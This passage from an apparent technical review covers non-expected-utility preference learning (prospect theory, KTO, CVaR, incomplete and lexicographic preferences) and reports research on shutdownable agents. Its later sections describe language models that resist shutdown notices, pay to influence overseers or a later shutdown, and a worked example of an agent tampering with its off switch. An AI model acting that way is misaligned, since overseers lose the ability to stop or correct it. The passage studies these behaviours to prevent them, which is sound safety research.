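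The weights also account for both Allais choices. Moving from certainty to a 99% chance lowers the weight from 1 to 0.91, whereas moving from 34% to 33% lowers it by about 0.005. The parameters do not fit Allais's original version, though, which offered a choice between a certain 1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. With these parameters, the 1992 formula gives the gamble a higher value, although many people take the certain million.

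With a fixed reference point, only the probability weighting breaks the independence axiom. Without that weighting, the value function is an ordinary utility function with a kink, and preferences that maximize its expected value satisfy all four vNM axioms.

### What a learner infers from one gamble

Suppose the same person can have 8 for certain or a 5% chance of 100. The 5% chance gets a weight of 0.132, so the gamble is worth $0.132\times57.5=7.6$ on the value scale, while the certain 8 is worth 6.2. The person takes the gamble and would want about 10 for certain to give it up.

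A learner that assumes people maximize expected reward can fit this choice only by assigning the prize a large reward. If getting 8 has a reward of 8 and getting nothing has a reward of 0, the prize's reward $R$ must satisfy $0.05R>8$, so it must exceed 160. The learner then values a 50% chance of the prize at more than 80. But the person gives a 50% chance a weight of only 0.42 and would exchange that gamble for about 37. A policy trained on the learned reward would turn down a certain 70 for the gamble, even though the person would prefer the 70.

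### Simulated users and a robot

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested whether this error harms reward learning. In their simulation, a robot among pedestrians picks one of seven movements, such as slowing down or turning left. They ran each movement 50 times in each scene and described each run with five features: clearance from pedestrians, how far the robot made pedestrians deviate, progress towards its goal, smoothness and collisions. The true reward was a fixed weighted sum of these features.

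Three simulated users then compared pairs of movements. One user maximised expected reward, and the other two followed CPT, one with parameters from the 1992 work and one with stronger loss aversion and probability weighting. Their choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, with each movement's value as its score. If one run in 50 ends in the worst loss, the expected-reward user gives that outcome a weight of 2%. By the study's weighting formula, the CPT users give it about 8% and 14% respectively.

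The team trained two learners on these choices, one that assumed expected reward and one that estimated CPT parameters along with the reward. They measured regret in new scenes, meaning the value lost by following the learner's preferred movement instead of the user's. With CPT users, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-reward learner's stayed higher. With the expected-reward user, the extra parameters made the CPT learner less efficient than the other learner. Tung and colleagues plot the results as curves from five random seeds but don't give numerical values.

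Simulated users can show that the wrong model of risk does damage if people follow prospect theory, but not that people actually follow it when judging robots. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

The comparison also gives CPT an advantage unrelated to the independence axiom. The expected-reward learner could use only a linear weighted sum, so it could not represent loss aversion, which the vNM axioms allow. An expected-utility learner with a steeper penalty for losses might have closed part of the gap. Regret measures only the resulting choices, so it cannot confirm Tung and colleagues' suggestion that the CPT learner can separate what users value from how they treat risk. A learner could score well with errors in both that cancel out.

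### Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation

The best-known use of prospect theory in language-model training is Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for data that label single responses as desirable or undesirable. It starts from the log-ratio

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)}$$

which is positive when training has made a response more likely. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Training maximises the average of

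$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is desirable}\\\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

| Part of prospect theory | What KTO does with it |
|---|---|
| Reference point | Keeps it, with a rough estimate of the KL divergence |
| Diminishing sensitivity | Keeps it, but uses a logistic curve because the original exponent makes training numerically unstable |
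| Loss aversion | Leaves it adjustable, with $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$ by default |
| Probability weighting | Omits it |

Ethayarajh and colleagues omit probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that breaks independence, because people don't see a language model's full distribution of responses. The remaining gains and losses are changes in log-probability, which users don't experience as outcomes. Ethayarajh and colleagues also recommend giving desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, whereas loss aversion would give undesirable examples more weight. They suggest weighting undesirable examples more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic answers.

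The loss aversion parameters have a simple effect. Suppose a share $q$ of labels call a response desirable, and write $s$ for $\sigma(\beta(r_\theta-z_0))$. The response's average value is

$$q\,\lambda_D\,s+(1-q)\,\lambda_U\,(1-s)$$

This is linear in $s$, so with the reference point held fixed, as in KTO's gradient, training makes the response more likely if $q\lambda_D>(1-q)\lambda_U$ and less likely otherwise. By default, $\lambda_D=\lambda_U$, so a response becomes more likely only if a majority approve of it. If $\lambda_U$ were 2.25 times $\lambda_D$, as in the 1992 value function, the threshold would be 69% approval.

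A KTO policy still has an implied scalar reward. Rearranging the RLHF solution from the first section gives a reward of $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a constant for each prompt, which ranks every response. Any policy that gives every response some probability has such a reward. But KTO learns no separate pairwise score that could represent a preference cycle, and it cannot leave two responses unranked.

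### How KTO's results have held up

In the original tests, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's accuracy from 40.0% to 53.5%. Replacing KTO's curved value function with a straight line cut accuracy on a reasoning benchmark from 52.6% to 6.1%.

These benchmarks have right and wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence about human attitudes to risk. A more plausible explanation, from Ethayarajh and colleagues, is that the logistic curve flattens at both ends, so KTO largely ignores examples far from the reference point, many of which may have wrong labels. This flattening can also make KTO ignore difficult examples that it needs to learn.

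Later comparisons have not reproduced the large advantage. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K problems with the same code and data. The table gives accuracy in percent. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over a response's length and needs no reference model.

| Parameters | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
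| 0.5 billion | 33.97 | 33.81 | 26.08 |
| 1.5 billion | 49.08 | 51.15 | 38.67 |
| 3 billion | 14.44 | 15.31 | 6.90 |
| 7 billion | 83.85 | 80.21 | 85.82 |

The 3-billion-parameter scores are low because that model often put its answers in the wrong format. KTO and DPO had similar scores at the three smaller sizes, and DPO scored 3.6 points higher at the largest. Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 versions of DPO, including KTO. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons.

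Results for open-ended chat are no more favourable to KTO. *SimPO* (2024) reports that its method's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 7.6 to 11.6 points higher than KTO's in four settings. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports that its method beat KTO on Anthropic's HH data. Developers may tune their own methods more carefully than their rivals', so the independent benchmark in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is more informative. It covered 16 algorithms, including KTO, in over 3,500 training runs. DPO was among the five that consistently did best, but KTO was not.

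KTO's clearer advantage is that it can learn from unpaired responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it on one labelled response per prompt, which gave it 72% less data than DPO. It beat reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO, although the error margins overlap. A company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can therefore train on them directly with KTO, whether or not its users are loss-averse.

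### Adding the weighting back

In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues restored the missing part, the distortion of probabilities. They assumed that people distort a language model's probabilities in the same way they distort the odds of winning money, because measuring the distortion over so many possible outputs is intractable. From this they derived a rule for discarding some tokens during training. They then simplified the rule to clipping, which keeps the ratio of each token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model between 0.22 and 4.48. They also replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy every few steps.

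With these changes, DPO, KTO and GRPO (a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm) trained Llama 3 8B about as well on a fixed dataset as on fresh responses. Without them, training on fresh responses gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those from the fixed dataset.

The result supports the training recipe more than the psychology behind it. Replacing the reference model produced most of the improvement, and the justification for that step is a changing standard of comparison rather than distorted probabilities. Clipping was needed to close the rest of the gap, but developers already used it to stabilise training. The recipe also worked on mathematical reasoning, where Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human utility seems irrelevant.

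### Imposing caution instead of learning it

A developer may want a cautious policy regardless of what annotators think about risk. One way to get one is to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 25%. The developer chooses the percentage, so training on preference data cannot correct it.

Maximising CVaR can lead to choices that the people a policy is meant to serve would reject. With a 5% chance of winning 100, the worst 25% of outcomes are all zero, so CVaR at that level excludes the possible win, and a policy that maximises it chooses a certain 1 over the gamble. The person in the earlier example preferred the gamble to a certain 8, which is the risk-seeking that prospect theory predicts for unlikely gains.

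CVaR also breaks independence. In the Allais choices, an agent that averages the worst half of its outcomes strictly prefers the certain 2,400 in Choice 1 but is indifferent in Choice 2, where the worst half of the outcomes is zero under both options.

In the main version of their preference game, Horwitz and colleagues apply such a measure to each response's match-ups, which gives more weight to the opponent's strongest replies. In the running example, where the opponent plays A, B and C equally often, A has the best average win rate, at 57%. But if only the worst third of match-ups counts, C is best, with 40% against 30% for A and 10% for B. Horwitz and colleagues prove that one policy playing itself can still find a unique equilibrium if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the risk measure's distortion.

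The language models were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and harm separately. A model won a comparison only if its answer was both preferred and safer. The table gives the average win rate, in percent, on the worst 12.5% of 100 prompts in each set. Entropic risk gives exponentially more weight to worse outcomes, and $\tau$ sets the strength of this effect.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Safety and preference conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
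|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic, $\tau=5$ | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Entropic, $\tau=10$ | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

Horwitz and colleagues report that risk-adjusted training improved the worst cases without lowering the average win rate. But only the version with $\tau=10$ beat ordinary training on all four sets, and the other three versions did slightly worse on both harm sets. The worst 12.5% of 100 prompts is only 12 or 13 prompts, and the reported margins of error range from about 5 to 12 points.

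The objective also protects a response against strong opposing answers to the same prompt, whereas the table reports a test for prompts on which the policy does badly. If the preference model has already averaged over people, the objective doesn't deal with a response that half of them love and half hate. Applying a risk measure across groups of annotators would address this, and the framework allows it, but the group versions that Horwitz and colleagues tested used levels of harm instead. Those versions did a few points worse than the main methods.

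### What comparisons leave undetermined

Annotators who compare finished responses aren't choosing between gambles, and Tung and colleagues note that robot studies often show one fixed path for each action. Annotators could see a sample of results from each policy, but a sample can easily miss rare failures. A failure with a 5% chance of occurring has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 samples. Psychologists have also found that people who learn the odds from samples often give rare events too little weight. A probability-weighting curve fitted to choices with stated odds could therefore give rare events too much weight when annotators give them too little.

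Even choices between explicit gambles may not separate the value function from the weighting. If every gamble offers one prize or nothing, the person ranks them by $w(p)\,v(x)$, and raising both functions to the same power $k$ leaves the ranking unchanged:

$$w(p)\,v(x)>w(q)\,v(y)\iff w(p)^k\,v(x)^k>w(q)^k\,v(y)^k$$

Raising the 1992 value function for gains and its probability weights to the power $k=1/0.88$ makes the value function a straight line and changes the weights for 5% and 50% from 0.13 and 0.42 to 0.10 and 0.37. Both versions predict the same favourite in every choice between gambles that each offer a single prize or nothing. Their predictions can differ when a gamble has two different prizes.

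An expected-utility learner can fit some of the same data without weighting probabilities. The person values a 5% chance of 100 the same as 10 for certain, and a 50% chance of 100 the same as about 37 for certain. Utilities of 0.05 for 10, 0.5 for 37 and 1 for 100 match both facts. The model fails only on some new choices, such as a 10% chance of 37 against a 5% chance of 100. It rates these as equal, but the person prefers the 5% chance of 100, which is worth 7.6 on their own value scale, compared with 4.5 for the other option. A dataset therefore needs comparisons like Allais's to reveal the violation.

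Comparisons don't determine the reference point either. Two responses with rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same Bradley-Terry choice probabilities as two with rewards of 3 and 1. If the reference point is 0, the weaker response is a loss in the first case and a gain in the second. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that preference likelihood alone does not identify prospect-theoretic values.

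Even if a developer overcame these problems and learned the person's weighting function, it would be unclear whether the policy should use it. With the person's values but the true probabilities, the 5% chance of 100 is worth 2.9 and the certain 8 is worth 6.2, so the policy would take the 8 that the person turned down. If overweighting small chances is a mistake, this choice is an improvement. The policy is then maximising an expected scalar reward again, and prospect theory has helped only to interpret the data. If the weighting is part of what the person wants, the policy's choice goes against their preference.

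### Plans that reverse themselves

When decisions come in sequence, expected reward has a practical advantage over non-linear weighting. Under expected reward, a plan's value today is the average of the values it could have tomorrow, so an algorithm can work backwards and choose the best action at each step. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms depend on this property, which non-linear weighting removes.

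Suppose an agent with the 1992 parameters has a 10% chance of reaching a choice between 40 for certain and a 50% chance of 100. At the start, the plan to gamble gives a 5% chance of 100, which is worth 7.6 to the agent, and the plan to take the 40 gives a 10% chance of 40, which is worth 4.8, so the agent plans to gamble. When it reaches the choice, the certain 40 is worth 25.7 and the gamble 24.2, so it abandons its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. An expected-utility agent would never switch, because the 10% chance multiplies the expected utility of both options equally.

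Tail-risk objectives have the same problem. An agent that maximises the average of its worst 90% of outcomes might have a 50% chance of reaching the same choice. At the start, it prefers the plan to take the 40, which scores 17.8, to the plan to gamble, which scores 16.7. Once it reaches the choice, the gamble scores 44.4 and the 40 scores 40, so it gambles instead.

A developer can optimise the whole plan from the start and force the agent to keep to it, or let the agent choose again at each step and accept a plan that looked worse at the outset. Exact optimisation is also harder with CPT. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) notes that CPT functions are usually non-convex, so improving a plan in small steps may not lead to the best one. Waldner and colleagues point out that games between several agents with prospect-theory preferences can have no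 Nash equilibrium, so self-play might have nothing to converge to.

Unlike a chatbot that gives one complete answer and stops, an agent that books travel or runs code over many steps can reverse its plan partway through. Its results are also much less certain when it starts.

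## Models with unranked options and strict priorities

The two remaining axioms are completeness, which unranked options violate, and continuity, which strict priorities violate. Neither kind of preference is visible in standard preference data. Most attempts to build them into AI agents come from a narrower concern about whether an agent will let people switch it off.

### Telling a tie from a gap

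An annotator who can't choose between a funny wedding speech and a moving one may find them equally good, or may have no ranking of them. The small-improvement test can distinguish these cases by making the funny speech slightly better, for example by fixing a clumsy sentence. If the speeches were tied, the annotator will now prefer the improved one. If they were unranked, the annotator may still be unable to choose between the improved speech and the moving one, even though they prefer the improved speech to the original.

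*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions of indifference and preferential gaps. A person is indifferent between two options if they weakly prefer each to the other, and has a preferential gap if they weakly prefer neither to the other. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 covers only indifference.

The test needs many comparisons because choices are noisy. Under Bradley-Terry, if two options are equally likely to be chosen, improving one by 0.1 in reward raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to only 52.5%. It takes about 1,600 comparisons for that shift to be twice the standard error.

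Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, argue that psychologists have shown that people's preferences are incomplete. In one experiment they cite, people compared a programme that fully cleans a polluted beach for $750,000 a year with one that partly cleans it for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% picked the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 12% gave answers implying that they preferred the full clean-up.

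The experiment shows that how people are asked affects their answers. Cailloux and Destercke treat this as incompleteness because they count a preference as real only if it stays the same under irrelevant changes in presentation. But people might instead have a complete ranking that changes with how they are asked. Cailloux and Destercke also mention two more direct ways to test for incompleteness. One is to let people declare options incomparable, and the other is to check whether people will pay a small price to postpone the choice.

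### Several utilities that must agree

A set of utility functions $U$ can represent gaps. The person weakly prefers gamble $p$ to gamble $q$ only if every function in the set agrees:

$$p\succeq q\iff \mathbb{E}_p[u]\ge\mathbb{E}_q[u]\ \text{ for every }u\in U$$

If the functions disagree, the gambles are unranked. With a single function, this is ordinary expected utility. Two functions are enough for the speeches:

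| Speech | Utility from humour | Utility from feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Funny | 5 | 2 |
| Funny, improved | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Moving | 2 | 5 |

The improved funny speech scores higher than the original in both columns, but neither is ranked against the moving speech. A scalar reward that averaged the columns would give the improved speech 4 and the other two 3.5 each. The original and the moving speech would then be tied instead of unranked, and the improved speech would rank first.

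Some options go unranked only because the learner doesn't yet know enough about the person's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke review robust methods, which keep every model that fits what a person has said so far and rank two options only if all of those models agree. More answers can help these methods rank more options, but not options that the person doesn't rank.

Planning with several utilities is computationally hard. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, avoid this by going back to a single number for each option, its rank. They give rank 0 to options that no other option beats, remove those, give rank 1 to options that no remaining option beats, and so on. In the example, the moving speech gets rank 0 and the original funny speech gets rank 1, although the preferences don't rank these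 two against each other. They prove that the rank is still enough to find a strategy with the best guaranteed outcome against any opponent.

### A reward for choosing run lengths at random

Thornley and colleagues train agents to have gaps in their preferences. They worry that a capable agent with the wrong goals would resist shutdown, since it could advance most goals further by continuing to run. They propose that an agent should have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Ties would not work here, because if every long run tied with the same short run, all the long runs would tie with one another, and the agent would be indifferent to how well it performed.

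They define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. (By this definition, a Bradley-Terry chooser has no preferences at all, because it never picks anything with certainty.)

Their reward function is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same small game many times, without being able to tell how many times it has already played. In run $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

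$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier runs of the length the agent has now chosen, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks when the agent repeats a length it has already chosen in more than $1/k$ of earlier runs.

With two lengths and $\lambda=0.9$, an agent that always collects everything it can earns 1 in the first run. In the second run, it earns $0.9^{0.5}=0.95$ if the length is the same as in the first and $0.9^{-0.5}=1.05$ if it is different.

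| Policy | Total after 2 runs | Total after 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same length | 1.95 | 18.8 |
| A fair coin toss before each run | 2.00 | 66.9 |
| One length for the first half, the other for the second | 2.05 | 101.6 |

The last policy earns the most, but to follow it the agent would have to know which run it was in. Without that information, the best it can do is toss a fair coin. Thornley and colleagues prove more generally that any policy that maximises the expected total chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

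DReST is a scalar reward, and training maximises its expected value in the usual way. The agent maximises an expected utility over a whole series of runs, but because the reward for one run depends on the others, its choices within a single run do not maximise any fixed utility of that run.

### Results in small games

In the first experiments, an agent moved around a grid collecting coins. In the main grid, a run lasted four moves unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins collected. They measured each agent's usefulness, the share of the available coin value it collected given the length it chose, and its neutrality, the entropy of its choice of length. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the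 time.

The DReST agents scored 0.90 for usefulness and 0.99 for neutrality. The ordinary agents scored 0.94 and 0.20 and pressed the button nearly every time.

Nobody would know $m$ exactly outside a toy grid, so the team tried leaving it out, with one coin fixed at 1 and the other worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, which means the agents still chose the less common length at least 11% of the time. A rough estimate of $m$ may therefore be enough.

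It is less certain that these agents have gaps. Each grid had its own agents, so no single agent took the small-improvement test. Dividing by $m$ also gives the best run of each length the same reward on every grid. An agent with plain ties would behave the same way if it scored each run relative to what the grid offered. The results therefore indicate gaps only if the agents' preferences don't depend on which options are available.

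In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 new ones.

| Algorithm | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

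The ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids, but the DReST agents were more useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random prevents overfitting. The usefulness measure may also favour DReST. An ordinary agent sticks to one length, presumably the longer one in most grids. If short runs are easier, an agent that often chooses them will score higher without being more skilled.

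### From coin tosses to shutdown

An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to obey a shutdown order would not be safe. Thornley and colleagues respond to this concern that a deployed agent can't choose how long it runs, but can only change the odds of a shorter or longer run. They argue that it won't give anything up to change those odds, because someone who is content to toss a coin has no reason to give anything up to bias it.

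With further assumptions, this leads to a rule that Cullen and colleagues call Neutrality+. When two options could produce the same set of run lengths, the agent chooses the one with the higher

$$\sum_{l}u(X\,|\,l)$$

where $u(X\,|\,l)$ is the expected utility of option $X$ if the run has length $l$. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length.

Suppose an agent expects 4 points from a short run and 10 from a long one, and each is equally likely. It could tamper with its off switch to raise the chance of a long run to 90%, but it would lose 1 point whichever run occurred. Tampering would raise its expected utility from 7 to 8.4, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would tamper. Under Neutrality+, the agent instead adds the points it expects from each run length without weighting them by probability. That sum is 14 if it leaves the switch alone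 and 12 if it tampers, so it leaves the switch alone.

Cullen and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, which they fine-tuned on 400 written versions of the coin game. On new prompts it always took the better coin for the length it chose, and it scored 0.97 for neutrality. They then gave it 100 prompts in which it could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. It chose to influence the overseer 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained on the ordinary reward. But a model that had learned to answer at random would also choose to do so about 50% of the time.

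The team's later write-up, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a better test with two larger models. In each of 500 prompts, the model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for every run length.

| Model | Average chance of paying, before and after DReST | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0%, 29.7% | 59.4%, 0.6% |
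| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.8%, 22.7% | 53.0%, 0.0% |

Both averages fell well below 50%, so DReST did more than add randomness. In control prompts where influencing shutdown also improved the score for each length, Qwen tended to choose it, as the theory predicts. Llama still tended to avoid it, so it may have learned partly to avoid that kind of option regardless of the score.

A fully neutral model would never pay. A model with a 23% chance of paying on each prompt would pay at least once in five independent choices 73% of the time. Always taking the model's most likely answer would nearly eliminate these payments, but it would also eliminate the random choice between lengths that DReST is meant to teach.

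### Objections to neutral agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents waste opportunities. Even if pressing the button lets a neutral agent collect far more coins, it presses the button only half the time. The number of coins it gives up can grow without limit, and the share it gives up can approach half with two lengths and nine-tenths with ten.

Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday idea. They reply that a deployed agent would act as if it were certain that it could not affect when shutdown comes, and that such an agent can still pursue long projects. This reply works for tasks whose length the agent does not control, but less well when staying on is easy and legitimate, as when a robot recharges its battery. Cullen and colleagues plan to test everyday usefulness.

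Thorstad also doubts that shutdown resistance is a serious enough problem to justify the drawbacks of this approach. He argues that one of the main formal arguments for shutdown resistance is about an agent that nobody has asked to stop, whereas a request to stop is evidence that continuing might do harm. He discusses an experiment in which three of thirteen language models kept solving maths problems after a shutdown notice 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance.

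These results suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. But Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals, and such agents may not care about requests. Neutrality could then be as hard to instil as good goals, though Thornley and colleagues think it should be easier because the length of a run is simple to observe and reward.

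Gaps also expose an agent to a money pump similar to the one for cycles. Suppose an agent has a long run worth 2 coins and has no preference between it and a certain short run. The agent may swap the long run for the short one, then swap that for a long run worth 1 coin, which is worse than what it started with. Thornley replies in a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, that the agent can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. To follow that rule, the agent must remember past offers. A deployed agent could do this, but DReST hides earlier runs during training, so it doesn't teach the rule.

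In the discussion of the later write-up, a proponent concedes that neutrality alone would not stop an agent from creating other agents, but argues that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to do this secretly, so people would probably notice.

### Learning strict priorities

Lexicographic preferences rank options by the most important reward and use the next one only to break ties. A scalar reward can produce the same ranking over a finite list of guaranteed outcomes if it gives the most important reward a large enough weight. The two differ when outcomes are uncertain. If a point of safety has a weight of 1,000 and a point of style has a weight of 1, a policy will accept a 0.05% chance of losing a point of safety to gain a point of style. A larger weight on safety only lowers the probability at which the policy makes this trade, whereas a strict priority rules it out.

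Learned rewards almost never tie exactly, so a lower priority would hardly ever count unless the model ignored small differences. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, give each reward $r_i$ a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$. If $d_i$ is option $x$'s lead over option $y$ on that reward, then

$$P(x\succ_i y)=\sigma\big(\alpha_i(d_i-\varepsilon_i)\big),\qquad P(y\succ_i x)=\sigma\big(\alpha_i(-d_i-\varepsilon_i)\big)$$

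where $\alpha_i$ sets how consistent the choices are. The remaining probability, $P(x\equiv_i y)$, is the chance that the difference is negligible, in which case the next reward decides:

$$P(x\text{ beats }y)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(x\succ_i y)\prod_{j<i}P(x\equiv_j y)$$

With two rewards, and with $\alpha=3$ and $\varepsilon=1$, an option that leads by 2 on the more important reward wins at least 95% of the time, however far behind it is on the other. If it leads by only 0.2 on that reward and trails by 2 on the other, it loses 87% of the time.

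Earlier methods started from a list of attributes and learned only their order. Hüyük and colleagues use a Bayesian algorithm to learn the rewards themselves, searching for a set that makes the observed choices probable. This also determines the order, because putting a reward first explains the choices well only if that reward overrides the others. Doubling $r_i$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ while halving $\alpha_i$ leaves every probability the same, so $\varepsilon_i$ can be fixed at 1. The learned size of the reward then determines which differences are negligible.

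Hüyük and colleagues illustrate the method with two medical examples. One is inspired by cancer treatment, where doctors weigh effectiveness against side effects, and the other by organ transplantation, where they weigh a good match against urgency and time on the waiting list. The researchers report that the learned rewards helped to explain the decision-makers' priorities and could improve policies trained on them. The examples demonstrate the method but don't establish how often real priorities are strict.

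Other researchers have since worked on planning with priorities that are already known. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a 2023 study of games with lexicographic preferences, which they treat as a special case of incomplete preferences.

### How a tolerance creates a cycle

Suppose a doctor puts effectiveness before gentleness but ignores differences in effectiveness of up to 1.

| Treatment | Effectiveness | Gentleness |
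|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0.8 | 3 |
| C | 1.6 | 0 |

A beats B because their effectiveness scores are within the tolerance and A is gentler. B beats C for the same reason. But C is 1.6 points more effective than A, which exceeds the tolerance, so C beats A. Tversky's gambles used the same pattern, with neighbouring chances of winning too similar to tell apart.

With $\alpha=3$ for both rewards, the model of Hüyük and colleagues predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% and C beats A 86%. These rates sum to 2.14, while any mixture of transitive rankings gives at most 2. The model was built to drop the continuity axiom, but these predictions violate transitivity too, so a policy that follows the model needs a target that can handle cycles, such as an equilibrium.

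### The case for putting shutdown first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that safe agents have to give up both the completeness and continuity axioms. It studies a game in which a robot learns a person's utilities from their choices and can act, do nothing or defer to the person. The paper proves that the robot always stays under supervision if the person is fully rational. If the person makes mistakes, the robot must also represent its uncertainty about what they want.

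Benavoli and colleagues argue against completeness by considering annotators who have to choose between options they can't compare. Such an annotator may choose differently each time, and the robot will mistake this for irrationality. They conclude that the robot's model of the annotator must allow for incomparable options. The training data would also have to include incomparable pairs, which Christiano and colleagues discarded.

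Benavoli and colleagues argue against continuity using the example of a robot that can be shut down. Suppose the robot adds a fixed value for staying on or shutting down to the value of its task. It will try to prevent shutdown if the fixed value favours staying on, and try to cause shutdown if it favours shutting down. The value therefore has to depend on what the person has asked for, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to learn from preference data. Even then, a valuable enough task could outweigh a finite penalty for disobeying. They want obedience to be worth infinitely more than any task, which requires non-Archimedean utilities. Ordinary numbers are Archimedean because enough copies of a small amount always exceed a large one. Lexicographic rewards are non-Archimedean because no amount of the lower reward adds up to any of the higher one.

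The proposal is clearest when disobedience is a definite act, such as rewriting a shutdown script. Most actions only change the chance that a shutdown will fail, often by very little. If avoiding any increase in that chance takes priority over the task, the agent may spend all its effort on reducing it. Tolerating small increases would let the agent do the task, but the risks accumulate. An agent that ignores increases below 0.1 percentage points could make 1,000 choices that each carry a 0.09% chance of disabling its off switch, for a total chance of 59%.

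## What deployed systems are trained on, and the obstacles to replacing scalar reward

Public evidence about how developers train deployed language models comes mostly from companies that release their models' weights. Recent accounts of models from NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI describe evaluating responses with programs that check answers, rubrics that list what a good response should contain, and LLM judges. Some judges compare responses in pairs, as a pairwise preference model does, but the usual training algorithms still need one number per response.

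### Reward signals in published training reports

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one pipeline in detail. After imitation training, NVIDIA trained the model on tasks with checkable answers, then on preferences, and then on checkable tasks again. For the preference stage, it replaced the usual Bradley-Terry reward model with an LLM judge. The judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

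*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that DeepSeek dispensed with scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, an LLM judge evaluates responses using rubrics. The judge is the policy itself, so training improves its writing and its judging together. DeepSeek kept GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO needs a number for each response, so the judge's evaluations must be converted to numbers before the update.

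Moonshot AI took a similar approach with its 2025 model Kimi K2. Kimi's announcement describes combining checkable and uncheckable tasks as the key challenge for reinforcement learning. Answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems receive a pass or a fail, according to a set of reader's notes, *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). For creative writing and similar tasks, the model acts as its own critic. The critic ranks responses by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics, some written by people, according to another reader's summary, *Kimi K2*.

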